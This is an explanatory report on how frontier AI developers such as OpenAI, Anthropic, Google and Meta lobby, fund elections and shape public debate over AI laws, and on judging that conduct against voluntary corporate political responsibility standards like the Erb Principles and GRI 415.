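# Standards for responsible corporate political conduct applied to frontier AI developers

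## How do frontier AI developers try to influence politics?

Corporate political activity is anything a company does, directly or through others, to influence elections, legislation, regulation or the public debate about them. Most large companies do some of it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, started late and have expanded quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby the US government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026.

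Governments are writing their first rules for frontier AI. Developers know their systems better than any legislator does, so their advice is valuable. That knowledge also gives them an opportunity for regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

### The companies, their allies and their opponents

The main developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also train models and sell the computing power that other developers need. Nvidia, whose chips nearly all of them use, lobbies on many of the same bills.

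The developers' best-known financial ally is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with billions of dollars invested in AI companies. Its two founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major donors to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Trump administration also wants to override state AI laws. Opponents include state legislators such as Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, who sponsored the most prominent state bills, advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, and a rival campaign network, Public First.

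Some AI companies favor more oversight, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog group, and Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore goes too far when he complains in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The measures they fight over

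Most of the disputes since 2024 concern six measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, covers the first five; the sixth is more recent.

- California's SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required a means of shutting a model down; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a safety framework, meaning their policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.
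- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, which the state had approved by mid-2026, goes further and makes outside evaluation compulsory.
- Federal preemption, a national law or order that prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules, has come up three times: as a ten-year moratorium that Congress dropped in 2025, as an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and as a White House legislative proposal in March 2026.
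- The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a voluntary pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to adopt internal controls, board supervision and outside audits.

### Lobbying, comments and trade associations

Registered lobbying is direct contact with members of Congress, their staff or senior executive officials on behalf of a client or employer. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and then file a public report every three months. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven lobbyists and lists contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. It also lists more than a dozen bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports and the KIDS Act on child safety online. The form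 requires a single total for lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

Lobbying reports do not have to state the company's position. Many entries in Anthropic's report give a bill number followed by "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so a reader cannot tell which provisions Anthropic meant or whether it wanted them kept or removed. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point about lobbying reports in general. This is a serious gap because the dispute is often over a single clause. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 gained a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025, but the final text omitted it. Reports that listed only the bill number would not show who had lobbied for or against that requirement.

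The federal report also leaves out the names of the officials whom lobbyists met, listing only their agencies. A person who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so the report need not name a chief executive who visits senators a few times a year.

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI between April and June 2026. Alphabet paid for 111 of them. Meta spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, as Ashley Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The younger companies are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all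 of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The table gives each company's spending in the latest quarter available, based on federal filings. The third-quarter 2026 amounts for OpenAI and Anthropic appear in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Amazon's amount, the oldest in the table, appears in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

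| Company | Registered federal lobbying | Period in 2026 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September | Gold |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September | Infobae |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September | Infobae |
| Google | $3.57 million | April–June | Axios |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | April–June | Axios |
| X (the social network that Musk merged with xAI in 2025) | $190,000 | April–June | Issue One |
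| Amazon | $4.4 million | January–March | Axios |

These totals are hard to compare because companies may choose between accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definitions in the lobbying law, while Nvidia uses a tax code definition that includes some lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. Analysts also calculate totals differently. Issue One gives Alphabet $5.3 million for April to June, well above the Google figure in the table, probably because it includes other companies in the group. POGO put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes that gap to the accounting methods, but the choice of method cannot make the combined total larger than the sum of the reported figures. Double counting is one possible cause, because outside lobbying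 firms file their own reports and a company's total already includes what it paid them.

Developers also comment on draft rules, which is a quieter channel. A federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule must usually publish a draft and invite public comments. These go into a public file, normally online and under the sender's name, and the lobbying law does not treat them as lobbying contacts because they are already on the record. Agencies also ask for views before drafting a rule, and OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in March 2025 in response to such a request from the White House. The channel is growing in importance. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes AI regulation as advancing through committees, consultations and comment periods instead of one sweeping federal rule. The public file generally omits sponsorship, since a professor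 or nonprofit that comments on a draft rule need not reveal that a developer paid for the research behind the comment. A company may also ask the agency to withhold commercial secrets.

A company can also lobby through a trade association, which represents many firms in one industry. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying between April and June 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One. Associations file the same quarterly reports as companies, so their total lobbying spending and the bills they lobby on are public. The reports do not show how much each member paid or which members supported or opposed a position. An association must identify any member that pays more than $5,000 in a quarter toward its lobbying and also helps to direct it, but a membership list on its website can satisfy this requirement. A company can therefore appear friendly to a bill in public while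 its association works against it.

Some of the developers' joint bodies are not registered to lobby. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, and Axios reported at the time that it did not plan to lobby.

### Money in elections

Federal law bars corporations from giving their own money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. A corporation may instead set up a political action committee, or PAC, and ask its shareholders, executives and other employees for voluntary contributions. Anthropic registered one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), each employee may give it up to $5,000 a year. It plans to support candidates of both parties and may give each one up to $5,000 per election. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft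 have had such PACs for years. Such PACs are the most transparent channel in American politics, though a small one. They must report to the Federal Election Commission every candidate they support and every donor who gives more than $200 in a year.

The large sums go through super PACs, which grew out of court decisions in 2010, chiefly the Supreme Court's in *Citizens United v. FEC*. A super PAC may raise and spend without limit, and may take money directly from a corporation, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors, and it must report large advertising purchases within 48 hours, or within 24 in the last days before a vote. If a donor is a nonprofit, however, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors. Donor reports are also due on set dates, so a committee that forms late can buy advertisements before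 voters can learn who paid for them. The advertisements need not mention the donors' cause. Leading the Future's, for example, have dealt with subjects such as immigration.

State law, rather than federal law, governs spending on state races, which matters here because so many AI bills are state bills. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reported that technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California's 2026 elections, with Google and Meta prominent among them. State rules can be stricter than federal ones. In a January 2026 California filing, OpenAI (2026) had to identify the companies that own its operating subsidiary, and the name of the committee it was funding, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

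A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on policy and may also support candidates so long as that is not its main purpose. It generally does not have to name its donors to the public, and since 2020 it has not had to name them to the tax authority either. Its annual return shows its total income and its larger grants to other organizations, but with extensions the return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027, a year after that year's election. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls election spending by groups that do not disclose their sources "dark money". Donors may still identify themselves, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

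Executives and employees also give as private citizens. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate $3,500 per election and a super PAC any amount. Recipients must report the donor's name, employer and occupation once the gifts pass $200. The Los Angeles Times used these reports to calculate that Anthropic employees had given $168,500 to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress. A company president who gives millions to a committee that would benefit the company may be acting on his own convictions, on the company's behalf, or both, and the law does not require him to disclose which. Election reports also omit gifts that are not campaign contributions, such as the $5 million Meta gave toward President Trump's White House ballroom, which The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) credits The Washington Post with uncovering.

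### Courts and public opinion

A company that loses in a legislature can challenge the law in court. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta and Google each went to court that month against California's SB 976, which restricts social media feeds for minors. Complaints, motions and rulings are public unless a judge seals them. In federal appeals, an outside group that files a supporting brief must disclose whether anyone other than the group, its members or its lawyers paid for it. Because of the exception for members, a trade association can file a brief without disclosing which member company paid for it.

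Much of a lawsuit happens out of public view. For example, a lawyer in a federal case can issue a third-party subpoena without a judge's approval. This is a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the case. The public may learn of the subpoena only if the recipient objects or speaks out.

The last channel is persuasion aimed at the public through advertising, policy papers, interviews and paid social media posts. Some of it is open, as when Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework under its own name in 2025 and offered it to legislators as a model. CSIS compares that framework with the state bills. Other persuasion comes through intermediaries. According to Lau and colleagues, Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws.

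Disclosure rules are weakest for attempts to sway the public. The lobbying law does not cover appeals to the public to press their representatives. Broadcasters must keep a public record of who bought an advertisement on a national political issue, but the record names the group and its officers, not its funders. Federal election rules do not require influencers to disclose that a political post is paid. These gaps leave room for astroturfing, which is paid advocacy made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

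### Legal, responsible, and right about policy

Nearly all of this is legal, but people who defend or attack a company's conduct often confuse its legality with other questions. Whether an act is legal depends on election, tax, lobbying and court rules. Whether it is responsible depends on what the company owes the public beyond those rules. The view that it owes something more is called corporate political responsibility. Whether the policy the act serves is good is a separate question that depends on what the policy would do.

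Whether a company supports good policy and whether it campaigns responsibly are separate questions. A company could secretly fund a misleading but lawful campaign for an excellent law through a nonprofit, while a rival opposed the same law openly and honestly but was mistaken. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections, including money from both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's. The center objects to unlimited political money, whichever policy it supports. Someone who wants stricter AI rules will find Anthropic's contribution easier to forgive than Brockman's, and someone who fears overregulation will feel the opposite, but those preferences don't settle whether either contribution was responsible.

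## What do existing standards of corporate political conduct ask of a company?

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument that a company owes society nothing beyond obeying the law. He held that a business has one social responsibility, to increase its profits "so long as it stays within the rules of the game", by which he meant open competition without deception or fraud.

Lyon and Doty, in *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility*, grant that this is a powerful position if companies take the rules as given, but in the United States they do not. Companies supply much of the money for election campaigns, dominate lobbying, and do a good deal of both out of public view. A company that lobbies to weaken a rule and then obeys the weakened rule has done everything Friedman required, but the rule may no longer protect the public. Companies can still take part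 in politics, since legislators need their knowledge. But when a company has helped to write a law, it cannot answer every complaint about its lobbying by saying that it obeyed that law.

The Erb Principles are a code for companies' political activity. They cover lobbying, election spending and public persuasion together, while most other codes deal with one or two of these. The corporate political responsibility taskforce at the University of Michigan's Erb Institute began bringing business leaders together to write the code in 2021 and launched it in March 2023. Elizabeth Doty runs the taskforce, and Thomas Lyon directs the institute. The taskforce also consulted more than 40 groups from across the political spectrum, according to *Erb Principles*, a summary on the institute's website.

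### The Erb Principles, clause by clause

The Erb Institute (2022) sorts 16 items under four headings: legitimacy, accountability, responsibility and transparency. It calls 13 of them foundational responsibilities and the other three discretionary, meaning that a company may take them up to show leadership. It uses the term "political activities" broadly to include philanthropy, funded research and messages to employees, whether the company acts directly or through someone else.

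Legitimacy is about whether a company should be involved in an issue at all, and its three items are all foundational. Political activity that uses company resources or managers' authority must reflect the company's views, not a manager's own, and must comply with the law. The company must not pressure or coerce "employees, shareholders or other stakeholders". It must also be able to explain its basis for taking part, and any one of three grounds is enough:

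- Contribution: the company helped to cause the issue, or its products, practices or people involve it in the issue.
- Commitments: the issue affects the business, matters greatly to key stakeholders, or relates to the company's purpose or commitments.
- Consequence: the issue threatens the systems on which the economy, society or life depend, and the company is able to help.

A frontier developer easily meets the first two grounds for legitimacy on AI regulation, and developers that warn of catastrophic risks from AI can claim the last one too. Legitimacy therefore does little to separate good AI campaigns from bad ones. It matters more when a company pays for messages about other issues. A developer that funded advertisements about immigration to elect a candidate friendly to AI could explain its interest in the election but would struggle to explain its interest in immigration.

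Accountability includes a duty that the Erb Institute calls "alignment", meaning that a company's political activities agree with its purpose, values and stated goals. "Consistency" is a clearer word here, because "alignment" in AI usually refers to making AI systems do what people intend. Three items are foundational. A company must strive for consistency in its own activities and in those of trade associations and other third parties that act on its behalf. It must set up a process for overseeing these activities and for consulting the people it will significantly affect. It must also take real steps to correct any inconsistency and give stakeholders a way to raise concerns. Consulting a broader range of stakeholders when it plans its priorities is discretionary.

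The word "strive" limits the first of these duties. A company whose trade association lobbies against the company's stated policy breaches the principle if it knows about the conflict and makes no effort to deal with it, but not merely because the conflict exists.

The requirements under the responsibility heading are the most ambitious. The company must support market rules that reward quality and price and that keep firms from shifting their costs onto others. It must protect constitutional democracy, the rule of law, civic freedoms and fair access to the political process. Its contributions to policy debates must be in good faith, based on evidence, and respectful of independent, peer-reviewed science. It must also strive not to contribute to harm to the environment, human rights or the public good. The company may also choose to promote civic engagement, provided it does so without bias,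 and to join public debate to advance the public good.

The clauses on market rules and the public good are hard to apply without first deciding whether a policy is good. A company that sincerely believes state AI laws would slow medical research can claim to serve the public by fighting them, and its critics can claim the opposite. The clauses on good faith and civic freedoms are easier to apply because they concern how a company campaigns.

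Transparency has three items, all foundational. A company must report publicly on how it oversees its political activities, all its direct political spending, its spending through trade associations and other third parties, and what it did about inconsistencies. It must be open about the issues it works on, its positions, its goals and its affiliations. It must also give elected officials timely and accurate information. These requirements go well beyond US law, which doesn't require lobbying reports to state the company's position.

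### The other main standards

The Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit in Washington, works with the Wharton School's Zicklin Center to publish the CPA-Zicklin Model Code, a set of rules that companies can adopt, and the CPA-Zicklin Index, which measures how much companies disclose. Both cover election-related spending but not ordinary lobbying. A company that adopts the code agrees to publish its direct contributions and any payments to trade associations and other tax-exempt groups that go toward political spending. It also agrees to have its board oversee this spending, not to press employees to make political gifts, and to review whether the candidates and groups it funds hold positions that conflict with its core values.

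The CPA-Zicklin Index covers the Russell 1000, roughly the thousand largest listed companies in the United States (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure*, 2025). Researchers read what each company publishes and answer 24 questions about its disclosure, policies and board oversight. A company earns points for disclosing the recipients and amounts of its payments to candidates, trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups, and for having a board committee that reviews the spending. It also gets credit for banning a type of spending. The points convert to a score from 0 to 100, and Visa scored 100 in 2025.

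Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2026) report in *2026 Proxy Season* that 391 companies in the S&P 500 disclosed or prohibited at least one type of political spending in 2025, up from 243 in 2015. The number with board oversight rose from 214 to 328. All three work for the Center for Political Accountability. The 391 is a generous count because a company qualifies by partly disclosing a single type of spending. A high score is also evidence of a good published policy but doesn't show that the published figures are complete.

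GRI 415 comes from the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes widely used standards for sustainability reports. A company that follows it reports the total value of its direct and indirect political contributions, in money and in kind, by country and recipient. GRI also asks companies to describe the main issues they lobby on, their stance on each, and any difference between their lobbying positions and their stated policies. That last item is unusual because it requires a company to point out its own inconsistencies. GRI's *Growing global demands for more transparency on lobbying* also advises companies to disclose more than the law requires, put the information in one place, review their trade association memberships regularly and give the board oversight.

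In 2010 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on lobbying that urges governments to make public who lobbies, for whom and about what. A 2024 revision extends this to influence through think tanks, nonprofits and other third parties. Under the recommendation, companies and lobbyists share responsibility for honest dealing, but it is not binding, even on governments.

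The Responsible Lobbying Framework is the strictest of these texts. According to The Good Lobby's *Scorecard Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024), several civil society groups wrote it in 2020 to hold companies to account during a confidential dialogue. Its five principles include transparency and consistency. Under the framework, an organization should disclose the amount and nature of all its lobbying, whether paid or unpaid, direct or through intermediaries, and should be able to make a public interest case for its positions. Lobbyists who break the organization's policies should face "substantial public sanctions", a provision The Good Lobby found in no other standard.

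The Responsible Lobbying Framework's *The Good Lobby Tracker Launched to Assess Standards for Corporate Political Activities* reports that the world's 25 largest food and beverage companies scored an average of 21% when the Access to Nutrition Initiative assessed them against the framework in 2022. An AI developer that scored poorly would therefore not be unusual. AI firms have begun to write standards too, including OpenAI's for AI advocacy groups, but the older standards are a better basis for judgment because their writers had no stake in the disputes they were writing about.

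### How thorough are the standards?

The Good Lobby (2025), a nonprofit based in Brussels, rates the standards rather than the companies. The first edition of its ratings, in 2023, covered 26 standards, and the latest covers 27. Each standard can earn up to 200 points across 30 questions. Lobbying and advocacy carry the most weight, with 52 points, followed by the publication of lobbying policies and positions, with 37. Political contributions are worth 25 points and influence through third parties 16. The average score rose from 31% of the available points in the first edition to 36% in the latest.

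Many of the 27 are ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records, which data firms sell to investors. Bloomberg's came last, with 20 points. The Good Lobby drew on the CPA-Zicklin Index when writing its criteria, but the index is not on the list.

| Standard | First score, 2023 | Latest edition | Latest rank of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Lobbying Framework | 106 | 139 | 1 |
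| Erb Principles | 75 | 116 | 3 |
| OECD lobbying principles | 103 | 103 | 5 |
| GRI 415 | 68 | 66 | 14 |

The Good Lobby's *Scorecard Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* gave the principles 75 points in autumn 2023. A revised scorecard that December gave them 116, the same score as in the latest edition. The 41-point gain therefore came with that revision rather than between the two editions, and the text of the principles had not changed.

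The December version of The Good Lobby's *Scorecard Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* does not explain why the Principles gained 41 points. The earlier version gave them zero for lobbying policies and positions, and zero for employees and internal policy. The December version removes both zeros, and its only criticisms are of missing detail, for example on which policy files a company lobbies about. The original zero for policies and positions was harsh, since the transparency clause calls on companies to outline both. Correcting it explains only part of the gain, because that category is worth 37 points, 10 of which are for the missing policy files. At least 14 of the extra points must therefore have come from other categories.

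The most likely explanation is that The Good Lobby reread the same text more generously. It lets publishers of standards review their scores, and The Good Lobby (2025) acknowledges that these reviews led to some adjustments in the latest edition. The Erb Principles later fell from second place to third when the Responsible Lobbying Framework's score rose from 106 points to 139, an increase The Good Lobby attributes to "new analysis and information" about the framework. Scores that can change this much on a second reading are a rough guide. They can distinguish the Erb Principles from Bloomberg's rating but not from the OECD's text.

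The Good Lobby found that most standards focus on direct lobbying and cover little of companies' issue advertising, sponsored research and campaigns that mobilize the public. It also found that nearly all of them rely on companies' own reporting, and that none includes a systematic check for lobbying scandals. An outsider judging a company therefore has to use the standards as a list of questions and look for the answers in filings, court records and the press.

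### The consistency test

Three tests follow from the clauses in these texts that an outsider can apply without deciding whether a company is right about AI policy. The tests therefore exclude the duties on market rules and the public good. The consistency test compares a company's political activity with its stated values.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the company lobby for what it says in public that it wants? | Erb accountability; GRI 415 on differences between lobbying and stated policy |
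| Do the trade associations, nonprofits and committees it funds push the same way? | Erb accountability, which extends to third parties; the Model Code's review of recipients |
| Does its board or another senior body look for conflicts? | Erb accountability; Responsible Lobbying Framework |
| When a conflict comes to light, does the company do something about it? | Erb accountability, on addressing inconsistency |

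The texts of the standards strongly support testing whether a company's lobbying matches its public statements, but a company can pass this test by promising very little. A developer that openly opposed all AI regulation and lobbied accordingly would pass, while one that professed deep concern for safety and lobbied for most of a good bill could fail. The test helps show whether the public can believe what a company says, but it is a poor way to judge whether the company's positions are right.

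Judging whether a company's lobbying conflicts with its public statements takes some care. A company may support a bill in general and still want a clause removed. It may also change its mind, and then what matters is whether it did so openly. Broad statements of values, such as a wish for AI to benefit everyone, fit almost any lobbying position, so it is fairer to compare specific statements with specific acts from about the same time.

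### The disclosure test

The disclosure test mainly concerns indirect spending, meaning political money that passes through a trade association, nonprofit, super PAC or other intermediary. Direct lobbying totals are already public by law.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the company publish its direct political spending, with recipients and amounts? | Erb transparency; Model Code; GRI 415 |
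| Does it publish what it pays to intermediaries that engage in politics? | Erb transparency; Model Code; Responsible Lobbying Framework |
| Does it state its position on particular bills and provisions? | Erb transparency, on issues, positions and goals |
| Can the public learn all this in time to use it? | Erb transparency, whose aim is informed decision-making |

This test has the widest support, since every standard described here deals with disclosure in some form. It is also the easiest to apply, because a figure is either public or it isn't. The question about timing is the only one that rests on a stated aim rather than a specific duty. It belongs on the list because voters can't use a report published a year after the vote, however complete it is.

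A company may disclose its own gift to a nonprofit, but it often has no control over whether the nonprofit names its other donors. It is therefore fair to judge the company by what it revealed about its own money and whether it chose an intermediary that would conceal it.

### The test of restraint toward critics

Restraint concerns political hardball, meaning lawful tactics that make it harder to oppose a company instead of answering the opponent's case. None of these standards has a clause on how a company should treat its critics, so the test has to combine four parts of the Erb Principles, each written for a broader purpose.

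| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the company avoid pressuring or coercing its opponents? | Erb legitimacy, on coercion of stakeholders |
| Does it answer them in good faith and with evidence? | Erb responsibility, on contributions to debate |
| Does it leave them free to speak, organize and lobby? | Erb responsibility, on civic freedoms and access |
| Does it give them a way to be heard? | Erb accountability, on stakeholder concerns |

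Much depends on who counts as a stakeholder, a term missing from the Erb Institute's list of definitions. Management writers often use the word for anyone who can affect a company or is affected by it, which easily includes a hostile nonprofit. But the clause on coercion names employees and shareholders before "other stakeholders", so a lawyer might argue that it covers only people with a similar tie to the company, such as customers and suppliers. The broader reading is better because accountability requires companies to consult people whom their politics will significantly affect, and advocacy groups often speak for those people. A company could still reasonably reject that reading.

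The good faith clause is more definite, because the Erb Institute defines the term as "sincere conduct free from malice or a desire to defraud others". A company that knowingly spread a false claim about a critic would clearly breach it. But sincerity is difficult to judge from outside, and a company that attacks a critic harshly may believe every word. The conduct covered by the clause on civic freedoms is easy to observe, but the clause also protects the company, because suing, publishing a rebuttal and questioning an opponent's funding are all exercises of civic freedom.

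None of The Good Lobby's 30 questions is about how a company treats opponents. The closest is a 10-point question on whether a standard includes a commitment to support democratic processes and equalize access to power.

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a general code of business conduct, offer some firmer support for the restraint test. Since a revision in 2023, they have urged companies not to put undue pressure on, or retaliate against, people who investigate or raise concerns about harm from a company's operations. This is close to the restraint test, but it concerns harm from a company's business and was not written for arguments over legislation.

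A finding that a company failed the restraint test should therefore carry less weight than a finding that it hid its spending. The test still allows a company to correct its critics, criticize them and ask who funds them. A company fails when its tactic works through cost or fear rather than by answering the critic, and so would work just as well against a critic who was right.

### Executives' own money

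The standards barely cover personal donations, a large gap in a field where individuals give millions. The Erb Institute defines political spending as money from the corporate treasury or from a PAC affiliated with the company. Its legitimacy clause covers managers who use company resources or their authority for their own political ends, but not executives who write personal checks. The Model Code forbids a company to reimburse employees for political gifts or pressure them into giving, but it does not apply to an executive who gives freely from private wealth. None of The Good Lobby's questions deals with such gifts.

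Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future therefore count as his own conduct under these texts, not OpenAI's, if he used no company money, staff or authority. There is a good argument that this is too lenient, because OpenAI stands to gain if the super PAC succeeds, and Brockman does not have to say whether he gave as a private citizen or as OpenAI's president.

There is also a good argument for leaving the line where it is. Executives are citizens with political rights, and a company that told them which causes they could support would be pressuring its employees, which the legitimacy clause forbids. It is sensible to report large personal gifts alongside a company's record without adding them to it, unless there is evidence that the company paid, helped or took credit. It is also fair to ask the company whether it agrees with the cause, since the question places no burden on the company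 and interferes with nobody's rights.

### How far do the standards bind anyone?

The existing standards are all voluntary for companies, and their commitments are modest. Supporters of the Erb Principles agree to start by adopting the Model Code, adopting GRI 415, or publicly ruling out the use of corporate treasury funds in elections. A developer could do only the last of these and keep lobbying as before. The Erb Institute runs no complaints process under the Principles and has no power to punish a supporter that ignores them.

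It is also hard to find out who has adopted the Principles. The Erb Institute's published text includes a statement of support in the name of "business leaders from a range of industries", but neither the text nor the summary on the institute's website names any companies. Neither document indicates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or another frontier developer has adopted the Principles, though one may have done so elsewhere. The tests therefore measure developers against a public standard that others wrote, and a developer that falls short of it is generally not breaking a promise.

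The main pressure on companies to disclose more has come from their shareholders. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, lets shareholders put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, though the result is usually advisory. In the 2026 season, allies of the Center for Political Accountability filed its proposal at 29 companies, calling for disclosure and board oversight of election spending. Ten agreed to adopt some or all of it. Six refused to put it on the ballot, though one of them agreed to part of it after the shareholder sued. Twelve held votes, and Carroll and colleagues put average support at 31.7%, down from 41% in 2025.

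Broadridge, which processes many shareholder votes, has a more encouraging figure. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, quotes a Broadridge executive who put average support for proposals on disclosing political spending at 42%, "a new high". The "new high" is doubtful, because Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025) put support at 42.2% in 2021, 23.3% in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. The 2026 report covers only the last five seasons, so the comparison probably left out 2021.

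The 42% average is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) found that five environmental or social proposals won a majority in 2025, all of them on political spending, and that the most popular environmental or social proposal in 2026, on greenhouse gas reporting, got 47.1%. If no political spending proposal did better than that, nearly all of them would need to have come close to 47.1% to average 42%, but only four of the Center's 12 votes exceeded 42.5%.

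Differences in method may explain this. Broadridge counts shares that investors hold through brokers and banks, and it includes proposals from other sponsors. If it also gives more weight to companies with more shares, a few large ones could raise the average. The Center's 31.7% is a more reliable measure of support for its proposal at a typical company. Most votes went against disclosure on either figure.

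Even this pressure may not last. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, largely stopped ruling on whether companies could leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) set out a repeal that would abolish the rule and leave such proposals to state law and each company's own governing documents. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority. In *Filling The Void* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects a court challenge if the repeal goes ahead.

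Shareholder votes have always been a weak check on frontier developers. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold shares with extra votes that give them a majority, so a proposal they oppose cannot pass. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the 2026 voting season and had no public shareholders to file proposals. Because they were private, neither was in the 2025 CPA-Zicklin Index.

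## Should a frontier AI developer be held to more than the law requires?

The codes of political conduct are voluntary, so anyone who judges a frontier AI developer by them needs a reason that the developer itself could accept. One reason covers all large companies, which help to write the laws they obey. The case for expecting more of frontier developers adds four claims:

1. Developers know more about the risks of their systems than legislators do.
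2. Much of AI safety still rests on voluntary promises, so the public has to rely on developers' word.
3. Some developers have declared that they exist to serve the public.
4. Developers can use their influence to shape the rules that would check them.

The case depends mostly on the claims about knowledge and influence. The claim about missions adds the least support and isn't necessary.

### What developers know

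Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, advise governments to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to build safe systems, and to add detailed rules later. They assume, rather than show, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Regulators' limited access is hard to dispute, because a developer can test a model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. Broad principles also make a developer's honesty more important, because when a law requires safety without saying how to achieve it, regulators depend heavily on the company's own account of what it did.

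One objection is that legislators need developers' expertise, and a company that expects criticism for lobbying may keep useful knowledge to itself. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) agree in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence, that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. But the codes set standards for how developers take part in debates about AI law, and none calls for them to stay out.

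Officials who rely on a company's advice because they lack its expertise will also find it hard to tell when that advice is slanted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers regulating technology seek expertise from dominant companies that have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency hearing where witnesses from an exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. Selective briefing of this kind is generally legal, so the public has to depend on the company's candor.

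### Promises and missions

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes developers' voluntary commitments as what actually governs the most capable AI systems. That slightly understates the role of law now that California has SB 53, but SB 53 does not require an outside evaluator, and the White House accord is also voluntary.

A company that tells legislators its commitments make a law unnecessary is asking them to accept its word in place of a legal duty. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought developers' published safety policies were already setting the agenda for regulation, though the researchers add that this is not always harmful.

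A developer that misleads the public about a bill also damages trust in its safety test reports, because the public has little besides the company's word to judge them by. The developer can reply that its lobbyists and safety researchers are different people, and that misconduct in one department is weak evidence of misconduct in the other. Whether the two go together is an empirical question, but outsiders who can't see into either department have good reason to discount the word of a company that has already misled them.

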